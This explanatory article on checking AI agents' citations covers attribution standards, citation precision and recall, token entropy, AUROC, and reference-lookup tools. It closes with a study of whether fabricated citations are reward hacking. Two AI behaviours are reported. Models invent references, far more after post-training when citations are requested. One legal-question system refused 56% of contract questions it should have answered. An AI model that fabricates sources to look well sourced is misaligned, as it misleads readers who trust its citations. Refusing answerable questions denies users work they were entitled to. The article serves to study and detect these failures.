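# Checking AI agents' claims against their cited sources: citation validators, hedging phrases and token entropy as signs of unreliable output

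## What is being checked, and how a check is scored

Citation checking tests whether the references in AI-written text support the sentences that cite them. The need for it has grown with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. Few readers have time to open every source, so developers put a layer of automatic checks, called a validator, between the agent and the reader. Some checks compare the report with its sources. Others examine only the agent's output, either by searching it for hedges (words such as "might" or "I think" that signal uncertainty) or by computing a score from the probabilities the model gave to its words as it wrote them.

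### Three questions about one citation

In a made-up example, an agent's report says, "Marrowby halved its water leaks within two years of fitting acoustic sensors (Dunmore, 2021)." This sentence is a claim, a statement that someone could check. The claim and its one reference form a claim-citation pair, the unit that validators judge. Someone checking the pair can ask whether a 2021 work by Dunmore exists, whether that work supports the claim, and whether Marrowby actually halved its leaks.

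The answers can easily differ. Dunmore's paper might exist and report exactly this result, but if the town's meters were faulty and the real drop was a fifth, the sentence is false even though the citation is good. Or Dunmore might have written a general survey of leak sensors that never mentions Marrowby, while the town's accounts show that the leaks did halve. The sentence is then true but has an unsupported citation, meaning a citation to a real source that does not support the claim. Or the agent might have made up a plausible surname and year. This is a fabricated reference, and the sentence can still be true because the model may have picked up the fact somewhere else. The only constraint is that a work that does not exist cannot support anything, which rules out two of the eight combinations of yes and no and leaves six.

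*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) separates truth from support in the same way. A model can be correct even when it departs from its evidence, or wrong because it faithfully follows a misleading source.

The three questions also take different amounts of work to answer. A person needs a library catalogue to check whether Dunmore (2021) exists, and the text itself to judge whether it supports the claim. Judging whether the claim is true may need the town's accounts, an engineer and several hours. A citation validator therefore normally stops at support, so a pass means that the sentence matches its source, though the source may still be wrong.

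### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, found that earlier studies of unfaithful text each used their own criteria and rarely published usable instructions. They proposed a common standard, "attributable to identified sources". Under this standard, a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s".

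Applying the test takes two steps because many sentences have no definite meaning out of context. In the paper's running example, a system answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". The annotator first works out the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and then checks it against the source. The source gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The sentence still passes because a hearer can work out his age from the dates. Support therefore includes some inference, and how much depends on the reader. Another example requires adding up the running times of three films and knowing that they make up the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy.

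In the journal version, Rashkin and colleagues (2023) had five annotators judge each output and took the majority decision. The annotators did not see the source during the first step, so that they could not use it to guess what an unclear sentence meant. An output with only partial support counted as not attributable. If Dunmore reports that the leaks halved over five years, the Marrowby sentence fails, even though most of it is right. The standard does not assess factuality or the quality of the source, which are left to other measures.

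Human judgments like these serve as gold labels, the standard against which researchers measure an automatic check. Having five people judge each sentence is expensive, so researchers looked for a model that could do the same job. The obvious candidate was an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. With the source as premise and the claim as hypothesis, the predicted probability of entailment becomes a score for how well the source supports the claim.

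Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, tested how well this works by running 12 automatic methods on 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. Their large entailment model averaged 81.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect method 100. Like Rashkin and colleagues, they checked only for consistency with the source. They argued that what is true of the real world depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever judges it.

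In the error analysis, scores dropped once the source text ran past about 200 words, though the entailment model still did fairly well on texts of more than 500 words. Small distortions were harder to detect. For example, one source described "philately" as the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined. The three best methods all misjudged a generated sentence that called "philately" itself a French word. An agent's report can easily contain errors this small, such as a shifted date or a dropped qualification.

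### Citation precision and citation recall

The "according to" test applies to one sentence at a time. Scoring a whole report takes two numbers. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support their sentences, and citation recall is the share of its sentences that their citations fully support. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both for human judges in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They argue for keeping both because a system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

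Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has two citations, and both support it. The second has one citation that supports it and one that is off the subject. The third has a single citation that does not support it, and the fourth has no citation. Three of the five citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 60%. Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. The fourth sentence lowers recall but does not affect precision. A validator that works through claim-citation pairs never checks that sentence, because a sentence without a citation forms no pair.

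Precision is harder to define when no single source supports the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the benefits of cycling that cites one page for better heart health and another for lower cholesterol. Neither page is enough alone, but the paper counts both citations as good because together they support the full sentence.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these ideas into rules that a program can follow. Their benchmark, ALCE, poses questions to a system, supplies a large collection of 100-word passages, and requires the answer to cite them. An entailment model then does the judging:

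- A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it has 0.
- A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the sentence's other passages entail it without that passage.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has 0.

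Both cycling pages pass, since removing either one leaves the sentence without full support. But a sentence might cite three passages, where the first supports part of it and the other two together support all of it. ALCE calls the first passage irrelevant, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it as long as no single passage supports the whole sentence. Two studies can therefore report different citation precision for citations of the same quality, so a comparison between them should start with how each defines precision.

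ALCE's judgements agreed reasonably well with human ones. Measured against human annotations, they were 85.1% accurate for citation recall and 77.6% accurate for citation precision. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the entailment model, which cannot recognise partial support and so marks citations down too often.

The systems of that period did badly on both measures. Liu and colleagues audited four commercial search engines in early 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentences. These figures are now out of date. The audit also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96), so readers still had to open the sources to check an answer that seemed helpful. Liu and colleagues suspect that systems raised their precision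 by copying from the cited pages, since copied text is well supported but often strays from the question.

Later work kept the two measures but changed how support is judged. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes proposals to replace entailment models with general language models and to split sentences into smaller claims before scoring them. The verifier is whichever model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and verifiers differ in how often they err. The survey still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

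### Signals from inside the model

A verifier compares a claim with its source, so it can find an actual mismatch between them. Hedge detectors and probability measures don't need the source, which makes them easier to run, but they can show at most that the model was uncertain. Someone must then measure how often that uncertainty accompanies error. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) makes the same distinction in its framework for financial firms, separating estimates of the model's uncertainty from comparisons with databases and retrieved documents.

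The distinction is slightly less clear for research agents, because a model's probabilities depend on all the text it has been given, and during a search that text may include the source. But no step of the calculation compares the finished sentence with the source.

The probabilities arise as follows. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and then one token is drawn or chosen from that distribution. Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a single step:

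H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Pesaranghader and Li illustrate token entropy with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". Suppose the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The terms −p ln p are then 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy H of 0.90 nats. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the terms would be 0.09, 0.15 and 0.15, and H would be 0.39. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for three options it peaks at 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

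An answer has many tokens, so a single score for it requires some way of combining them. The usual choice is mean token entropy, which adds up the entropies at all T steps of the answer and divides by T:

mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

*LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, credits the measure to Fomicheva and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to estimate the quality of machine translations.

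Averaging entropy over a whole answer can hide a single uncertain token. If an answer has five tokens with entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.90, 0.01 and 0.02, the mean is 0.20, and the one uncertain token accounts for nearly all of it. In an answer of fifty tokens, where the other 49 average 0.02, the mean falls to 0.04. The token that matters is just as uncertain, but it now has little effect on the score. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection to average entropy over long chains of reasoning, and it applies at least as strongly to a report of several thousand words in which a single figure is wrong.

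Mean token entropy also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure which fact to state, or sure of the fact and unsure how to phrase it, and either will raise the score. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, point out that "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." give the same answer and yet receive different token-level scores. A model that is certain of the fact can look uncertain merely because there are many ways to put it. (Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across several sampled answers, is an attempt to get around this.)

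Confident errors are a more serious problem. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token, entropy is low, and Pesaranghader and Li conclude that entropy measures fail completely in such cases. Refining the averaging does not help, because nothing in the calculation shows that the token is wrong.

Finally, the person running the check needs access to the probabilities. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the full distribution is available. For other models, access depends on the vendor. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors whose interfaces gave users access to token log-probabilities. Users often get only the most probable tokens at each step, and *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) estimates entropy from such a short list. *Certain but not Probable?*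 assigns the leftover probability to a single "other" token, which tends to make the result slightly too low. In the example above, combining the two tokens at 0.05 into one "other" token at 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.39 to 0.33, because the calculation no longer includes the uncertainty between those two tokens.

### Scoring a check

Most of these checks produce a number, such as a probability of entailment, a count of hedges or a mean entropy. Researchers test that number against gold labels and most often summarize the result as the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong output as riskier than a randomly chosen right one.

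AUROC is easiest to understand by counting pairs. Suppose human judges have marked two answers as wrong, with mean token entropies of 0.52 and 0.21, and three as right, with entropies of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.08. Matching each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.21 against 0.30, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect score gives 1. A result well below 0.5 means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

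AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of good outputs wrongly flagged at each flagging threshold, and the area under it equals the result of the pair count. The 81.5 that Honovich and colleagues report for their entailment model is an AUROC multiplied by 100. They chose AUROC over the measure common at the time, the correlation between a method's scores for whole systems and human scores for the same systems. A method can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many individual sentences, which are what a validator has to judge.

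An AUROC is only as reliable as the gold labels used to compute it. When Honovich and colleagues reread 100 randomly chosen examples from their datasets, they found 10 with the wrong label. At that rate, a flawless check would appear to err about one time in ten. They also reread 80 examples that all three of their best methods appeared to misjudge. Human annotators had mislabeled 35 of these, so the methods were right in nearly half the cases.

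The AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are, which has a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 citations are unsupported, and a check flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of its 17 flags, or 47%, are correct, even though it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags just 10% of the good citations. The false flags outnumber the correct ones because there are nine times as many good citations as bad ones.

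The table applies the same check, with the same 80% and 10%, to three batches of 1,000 citations.

| Unsupported citations in 1,000 | Caught | Good citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The AUROC is 0.85 in every row, so the validator hasn't changed. It looks worse in the last row than in the first only because the agent has improved.

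Researchers also call the share of flags that are right "precision", which is different from citation precision. For situations where errors are rare, Agnimo and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve as well as the AUROC. This area summarizes how the share of flags that are right changes as a check flags more outputs. A score that carries no information gets a value equal to the share of errors, which would be 0.5 in the first row of the table and 0.02 in the last. The measure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of errors.

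Whether 47% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged citations. If a person rereads only those, they check 17 citations instead of 100 and miss two bad ones among the other 83. If the system deletes every flagged citation, it removes nine good ones along with eight bad ones.

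## Checks that ordinary code can settle: quotations, numbers and whether a reference exists

A short program can check, without any judgement, whether a quoted phrase appears in the cited text and whether a percentage follows from the data file. Checking whether a cited work exists is slightly harder, but mostly involves looking things up. These checks take little computation and aren't affected by persuasive wording, but they answer narrower questions than they seem to.

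### Checking each file before the next agent uses it

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 agents that turns the code and results of a finished study into a scientific paper. Each agent submits its work as a file in a fixed format, and an ordinary Python program checks the file before any other agent can build on it. If the file fails, the program returns it to the agent that wrote it and gives the reason. The agent then has up to two rounds to fix it.

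References go through several of these checks. A search agent may shortlist only papers that a database search returned. The program then fetches each paper's abstract from OpenAlex, arXiv or Semantic Scholar, which are open collections of research papers or their records. A reader agent writes a summary card with quotations, and the program rejects the card if any quotation is missing from the abstract. When a writer agent cites a paper, it uses a citation key, a short label that points to an entry in the bibliography. Any key that doesn't lead to a fetched entry fails the check. No agent types a reference itself, so the system prevents fabricated references instead of having to detect them.

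The program checks numbers in a similar way. For every number the paper may print, an agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that compute the number from the raw results. The recipe must not simply contain the answer. Each number in the text is tagged with its recipe's key, and the program reruns the recipe whenever a writer edits the paper. If the text has 84.2 where the recipe gives 82.4, the edit fails. The program also rejects any comparison presented as statistically significant if its p-value is too high.

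In the main test paper, which is four pages long, all 107 tagged numbers matched when recomputed. This confirms the arithmetic, but not that each recipe measures what its sentence describes. A correctly calculated average over the wrong set of runs would also pass. Nguyen and Bagci cite an audit of agent-written papers in which most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. They rely on human co-authors to read what each recipe claims to compute.

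Over five runs the checks stopped 85 errors, but the largest group were about page layout, so the total is a poor guide to how often citations go wrong. Three of the checks also raised eight false alarms. One treated "not significant" as a claim of significance. Another rejected exact quotations because the text extracted from the PDFs contained joined letters and line-break hyphens. In one run, a check flagged nine references as altered when an agent had only tidied their dashes and accents. Nguyen and Bagci then changed that check to compare the content of each entry instead of its raw text.

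The program can't determine whether a cited paper supports a sentence, so a language model called the citation auditor does this. It compares each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract and marks the sentence supported, unsupported or unverifiable. When Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong citations in a finished paper, the auditor found all five in each of three attempts and flagged none of six untouched citations. This is encouraging, but the test was very small. Because the auditor reads only abstracts, it has to mark a claim unverifiable when the evidence is only in the body of the cited paper.

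Two people then audited five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618, in one of the single-agent papers. Overreach was more common, affecting five sentences across both systems, and it can occur even when every nearby number is correct. One abstract stated that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression.

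Nguyen and Bagci responded by having an agent list terms that were broader than a study's evidence supported, so that code could reject sentences that used them without qualification. On its own, this check caught two of the five overreaching sentences and flagged 12 of 173 acceptable ones. They wrote the rule after seeing the errors, so it may do worse on new papers. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew wrote about ninety times as many tokens. Four papers are too few to rank the systems, but there is no sign yet that the extra checking made the papers more accurate.

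*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI that also combines code with model judgement. A retrieval step collects bibliography entries before the writer agent starts drafting and again afterwards. Along with the manuscript, the writer must supply a map linking claims to their sources. A program checks those links, the paper's structure and length, and whether the file compiles. A separate audit agent then looks for numbers and conclusions that overstate or contradict the data. It works on a read-only copy, so it can't alter the evidence it is checking. Any failure goes back to the writer, and the loop starts again. Much as in ScientistCrew, code can confirm that a claim has a link to a results file, but a model has to judge whether the results support the claim.

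### Word overlap as a substitute for support

A search for exact quotations is no use once a writer paraphrases, and most cited sentences are paraphrases. A looser test counts the words that a sentence shares with its source. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, use this test in a system that answers questions about legal documents. The system retrieves relevant passages, numbers them, and instructs a language model to answer only from those passages and to cite them by number. Its validator splits the answer into sentences and checks that each citation points to one of the retrieved passages. It then computes the overlap between the sentence s and the cited passage e:

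overlap = |Ts ∩ Te| / |Ts|

Here Ts is the set of distinct words in the sentence and Te is the set of distinct words in the passage, so the result is the share of the sentence's distinct words that also occur in the passage. The threshold is 0.10. A sentence that falls short can still pass if its embedding similarity to the passage meets a threshold of 0.40. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

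If every sentence passes, the system delivers the answer. If not, the model writes a new answer under a stricter prompt. If that answer also fails, the system replies that the document doesn't contain enough information.

Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Marrowby halved its water leaks within two years" and cites this passage: "Marrowby fitted acoustic sensors in 2018. Water leaks did not fall in the two years that followed." Five of the sentence's eight different words (Marrowby, water, leaks, two, years) occur in the passage, so the overlap is 0.625. That is more than six times the threshold, even though the passage contradicts the sentence.

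The 0.10 threshold is also very lenient, although a stricter one would not fix this example. A sentence of eight different words passes if it shares a single word with its source. Passages can be 600 tokens long, and because the formula divides only by the number of words in the sentence, a longer passage can raise the score but never lower it. Unless the system first removes common words, matching "the" or "of" might be enough to pass. The embedding test can't catch these errors, because a sentence needs to pass only one of the two tests.

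Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested word matching on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels for whether a passage supports them. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. In the Marrowby example it is 5/19, or 0.26. The similarity between claim and passage was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones, so word matching barely distinguished the two. A verifier model did better, with average scores of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones. They therefore use word matching only to find candidate passages, and use the verifier to check whether each one supports the claim.

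CiteGuard-RAG's reported results are much better than this would suggest. Barua and colleagues report 98.3% accuracy and no hallucinations on 150 questions about housing law. But they counted hallucinations by the validator's own criteria, in answers that the validator had already let through. With validation switched off, accuracy fell to 8.7%, which they take as evidence that validation accounts for most of the system's accuracy. Yet with validation on, the system rewrote only 0.9% of its answers, so nearly all of them must have passed at the first attempt. Rewriting so few answers can't explain a drop of about 90 points. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the prompt or the way of scoring answers.

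The system did worse on other documents. On 200 questions about privacy policies, all its citations were valid, meaning only that each pointed to one of the retrieved passages, and the validator again found no unsupported claims by its criteria. Yet only 68.5% of the answers were correct. On 50 questions about contract clauses, all citations were again valid, but accuracy was 54%, and the system refused to answer 56% of the questions it should have answered.

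### Looking up a reference

An editor who receives a finished paper needs to check whether the cited works exist, with only the text of the bibliography to go on. A system that fetches every reference itself has little need for this check. Several tools from 2026 automate it, all in roughly the same four steps.

A citation checker parses each reference into fields such as title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifier, which is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a paper. Parsing errors can make a good reference look bad. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces CiteTracer, a tool in which a model compares the extracted text with an image of the reference and rejoins references split across columns or pages.

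**Searching the databases.** CiteTracer starts with the source that takes the fewest resources to search, a store of references it has already confirmed. It then follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as it can confirm the reference. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the AtomGPT reference checker, which searches only Semantic Scholar. If that index lacks the paper or is too overloaded to respond, the reference scores zero and the tool labels it a likely fabrication. In any lookup, a match is good evidence that a work exists, but a failed search may only mean that the tool searched the wrong place.

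**Comparing the fields.** Real references abbreviate journal names, shorten author lists and contain typing errors, so the tools have to tolerate some differences. CiteCheck, a tool built for scientific reports (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026, *CITECHECK*), compares titles by counting the single-character changes that turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer title. Changing "Acoustic sensors for leak detection" to "Acoustic sensing for leak detection" takes three changes in 35 characters, so the titles are 91% similar. The difference could be a typing error, or the titles could belong to two different papers, so the tool has to compare the other fields to decide.

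*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets different rules for different fields of a reference. It matches titles strictly but allows more variation in the format of authors' names. It also allows some difference in venue and year, because many papers appear first as preprints and later in a journal.

CiteAudit labels each reference real or fake, and one inconsistent field is enough for a "fake" label. CiteCheck has a language model score the match from 0 to 10 and sorts references into exact matches, minor errors (a real paper with some wrong details) and major errors (no matching paper). CiteTracer uses 12 codes, six of which name the faulty field. Three of the codes form a "potential" class for cases that the evidence can't settle, such as an author's nickname or a blog post that no scholarly database would list. That class matters for research agents because their reports often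 cite ordinary web pages.

All of these tools therefore use language models for part of the checking, but the models compare a reference with a record that the tool has found, so they don't have to rely on memory. Khajavi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 70.1% of references correctly from memory and 81.6% with web search. The full CiteCheck system, which uses the same model for the comparison, reached 88.9%.

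### What the tools catch

Neralla and colleagues ran the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabricated references from papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2025. The company GPTZero had found these references with its own software and confirmed them by hand. The AtomGPT tool gives each reference a score out of 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

It labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. It labeled 66 of the 100 fabrications "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified".

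The tool caught most of the fabricated references by their authors' names. On average, the titles scored 62 for similarity to the closest real paper, while the author lists scored only 8. Yet the formula gives the title more than twice the weight of the authors, and it replaces any missing field with the title score. A fabricated reference with a real paper's exact title, one of its three authors correct and no venue therefore scores 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3 and passes as verified. Two of the six fabrications it missed had exactly these scores. For another, the tool could extract only the title, so it used the title score for all three fields and gave the reference 100.

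Every reference in this test was fabricated, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. Neralla and colleagues point out that a tool flagging everything would have scored 100%. Even a failed search counts as a success here, because it produces a zero.

The same limitation applies to CiteTracer's result on real cases. Li and colleagues collected 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected for containing them, and CiteTracer detected 97.1%. The conference chairs had already spotted all of these, so the set may lack the fabrications that are hardest to find. A separate test used 2,450 references, including both genuine ones and copies in which a language model had altered particular fields. CiteTracer assigned 97.1% of the 2,450 to the right category.

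Wholly invented papers appear to be easier to detect than real papers cited with altered details. Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on physics references, some intact and some corrupted by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They report an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 for invented papers and 81.7 for real papers with altered details. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. A wrong year or a changed author is harder to judge because correct references vary in similar ways. Errors from sources other than GPT-4o-mini might be harder or easier to catch.

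### Real references that fail

Shi and colleagues provide better evidence on false alarms because both of their test sets contain real references. The generated set combines 3,586 references from bibliographic databases with 2,500 fakes made by altering genuine entries. The other set contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and public scholarly records. The table gives results for their system and four others. The general-purpose models in it are no longer current.

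| Checker | Fakes caught, generated set | Real references flagged, generated set | Fakes caught, real-world set | Real references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

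GPT-5.2 made no false accusations on the generated set and then flagged nearly half of the correct references in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes resemble real ones, since GPTZero caught 72.4% of both. That comparison covers only the fakes. GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17.4% to 47.0%, so a test on generated data can be a fair guide to how many fakes a tool catches and a bad guide to how many honest authors it accuses. (Claude-Sonnet-4.5 went the other way, after flagging almost everything in the generated set.)

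CiteAudit held up much better, but 25% of its flags were wrong in the real-world set, compared with 5% in the generated set. Most of that increase is because fakes were rarer in the real-world set, where they made up 14% of references, compared with 41% in the generated set. They would presumably be rarer still in an ordinary bibliography.

A much larger audit suggests what the flagged references consist of. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models for references in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The models had no search tools and cited from memory. Each citation received a score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year. A score of 80 or more counted as confirmed. That left 29,028 citations, or 42%, unverified, which Naser sorted by how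 closely they resembled a real record:

| Best match score | Category | Share of unverified citations |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss, a corrupted version of a real title | 31% |
| 30–49 | Loosely inspired by real work | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Outright invention | 6.0% |

Completely invented citations therefore made up about 1,700 of the 69,557, or 2.5%. Lowering the threshold to accept everything from 65 upwards cuts the unverified share from 42% to 17% and changes the ranking of the models. GPT-5-nano had the second-lowest rate of unverified citations at the strict threshold but the fifth-lowest at the looser one.

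To test the categories, Naser had a model with web search look for 75 citations from each of three groups. It judged all 75 of the confirmed citations to be real, 71 of the "probably real" ones, and 8 of those that had scored below 65. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 60% of the citations that failed the strict threshold refer to real works, and an editor who treated every unverified reference as invented would be wrong more often than right. The figure is rough because the samples are small and a model did the judging. Some of the citations to real works will also have a wrong author or year, so flagging them does catch an error.

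Naser also tested some filters that need no database. When a model produced the same citation in at least two of three attempts at a prompt, 88.9% of those citations matched a real record, compared with 28.6% of citations that appeared only once. A classifier that used only the text of the reference, with features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name, reached an AUROC of 0.876. On citations from models left out of its training data, the AUROC averaged 0.834, and for one of those models it was 0.672. That is good enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to reject any without looking them up.

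Because a large share of flagged references are near misses, deleting one may remove a good source from the report. If the search has found the paper that the reference resembles, the tool can propose the correct entry, and a person can confirm that it is the right source for the sentence.

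## Fabricated references when a prompt demands citations

In the audit of ten models, Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references. The parser found no citations in the 3,030 answers, though it was stricter here and may have missed informal mentions. Asking for references may therefore contribute to their fabrication.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the title's question in four experiments, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analyses before running any model. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks sourced. A rater can see at a glance that an answer has a reference, but has to look it up to find out whether the work exists.

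### The questions and the models

The 900 questions cover three domains: US federal case law, scientific papers, and medical research, where about 60% of the pool consists of Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence). Each domain has 100 questions of each of three types, which the paper calls cells:

- **Known works** are widely cited. The scientific papers, for example, have at least 1,000 citations each.
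- **Obscure but real works** have between 2 and 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them.
- **Unanswerable questions** ask about works that don't exist, so any reference offered in reply is a fabrication.

Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest. If models instead fabricate only because they can't recall the right reference, they should behave much the same on the obscure and the unanswerable questions.

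For the unanswerable questions, Naboulsi had to establish that each invented work was missing from the literature. Naboulsi first searched for its title in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener, a database of US court opinions, and discarded the question if any record's title was close. Naboulsi then used SPECTER, a model that produces embeddings of scientific papers, to compare the invented work with the five nearest search results, and discarded the question if a similarity was 0.85 or more. In a trial, this second step rejected all 30 known near-duplicates, but also three of six pairs of papers that were merely related. It therefore errs towards discarding usable questions, which is safer than keeping answerable ones.

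Naboulsi used open-weight checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization towards the kind of answer that raters chose, and a final stage that is reinforcement learning in two of the three original families. Naboulsi took the base model and a checkpoint from each of the three stages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, which makes twelve. Three more came later, namely another post-trained version of the larger Llama and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

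Each checkpoint answered every question from memory under four prompts. One was the question alone, and the others added a request for at least two academic citations, a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation, or a request for at least three substantial paragraphs with no mention of sources. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was fabricated, and as clean if it had no citations.

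### The effect of asking

The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation, averaged over the three types of question.

| Checkpoints | Bare question | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

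Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained checkpoints than in base ones on the twelve, and by 41.5 points more on the fifteen. Similar gaps appeared in all three domains.

The increase in fabrication among post-trained models is a more reliable finding than the fall among base models, because base models often ignore the instruction to cite. Across all prompts, the OLMo base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. The Qwen base model does cite, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why.

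Asking for citations might also increase fabrication just by making answers longer, which leaves more room for references. The prompt asking for three paragraphs tests this. Among the post-trained models in the original twelve checkpoints, the citation request led to 28.4 points more fabrication than the three-paragraph request, so length explains only part of the increase.

With the procedure that Naboulsi originally registered, that figure is 12.6 points. The procedure searched databases for each citation, accepted every match as real, and used a judge model with web search to examine only the citations that the databases hadn't confirmed. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of the accepted matches by hand, eight were fabrications. A fabricated reference can match if, for example, it carries a genuine identifier that belongs to a different paper. Naboulsi sent 6,852 accepted citations to the judge,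 which classified 27% of them as fabricated. The errors mattered most for answers to the citation request, so correcting them widened the gap. A database match is weaker evidence than it seems unless the tool compares the whole record.

Telling the models that they could be uncertain, by contrast, cut the observed fabrication rate from 29% to 8% on obscure works and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions, with all twelve checkpoints pooled. Some checkpoints benefited far more than others, but adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort.

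### Before and after post-training

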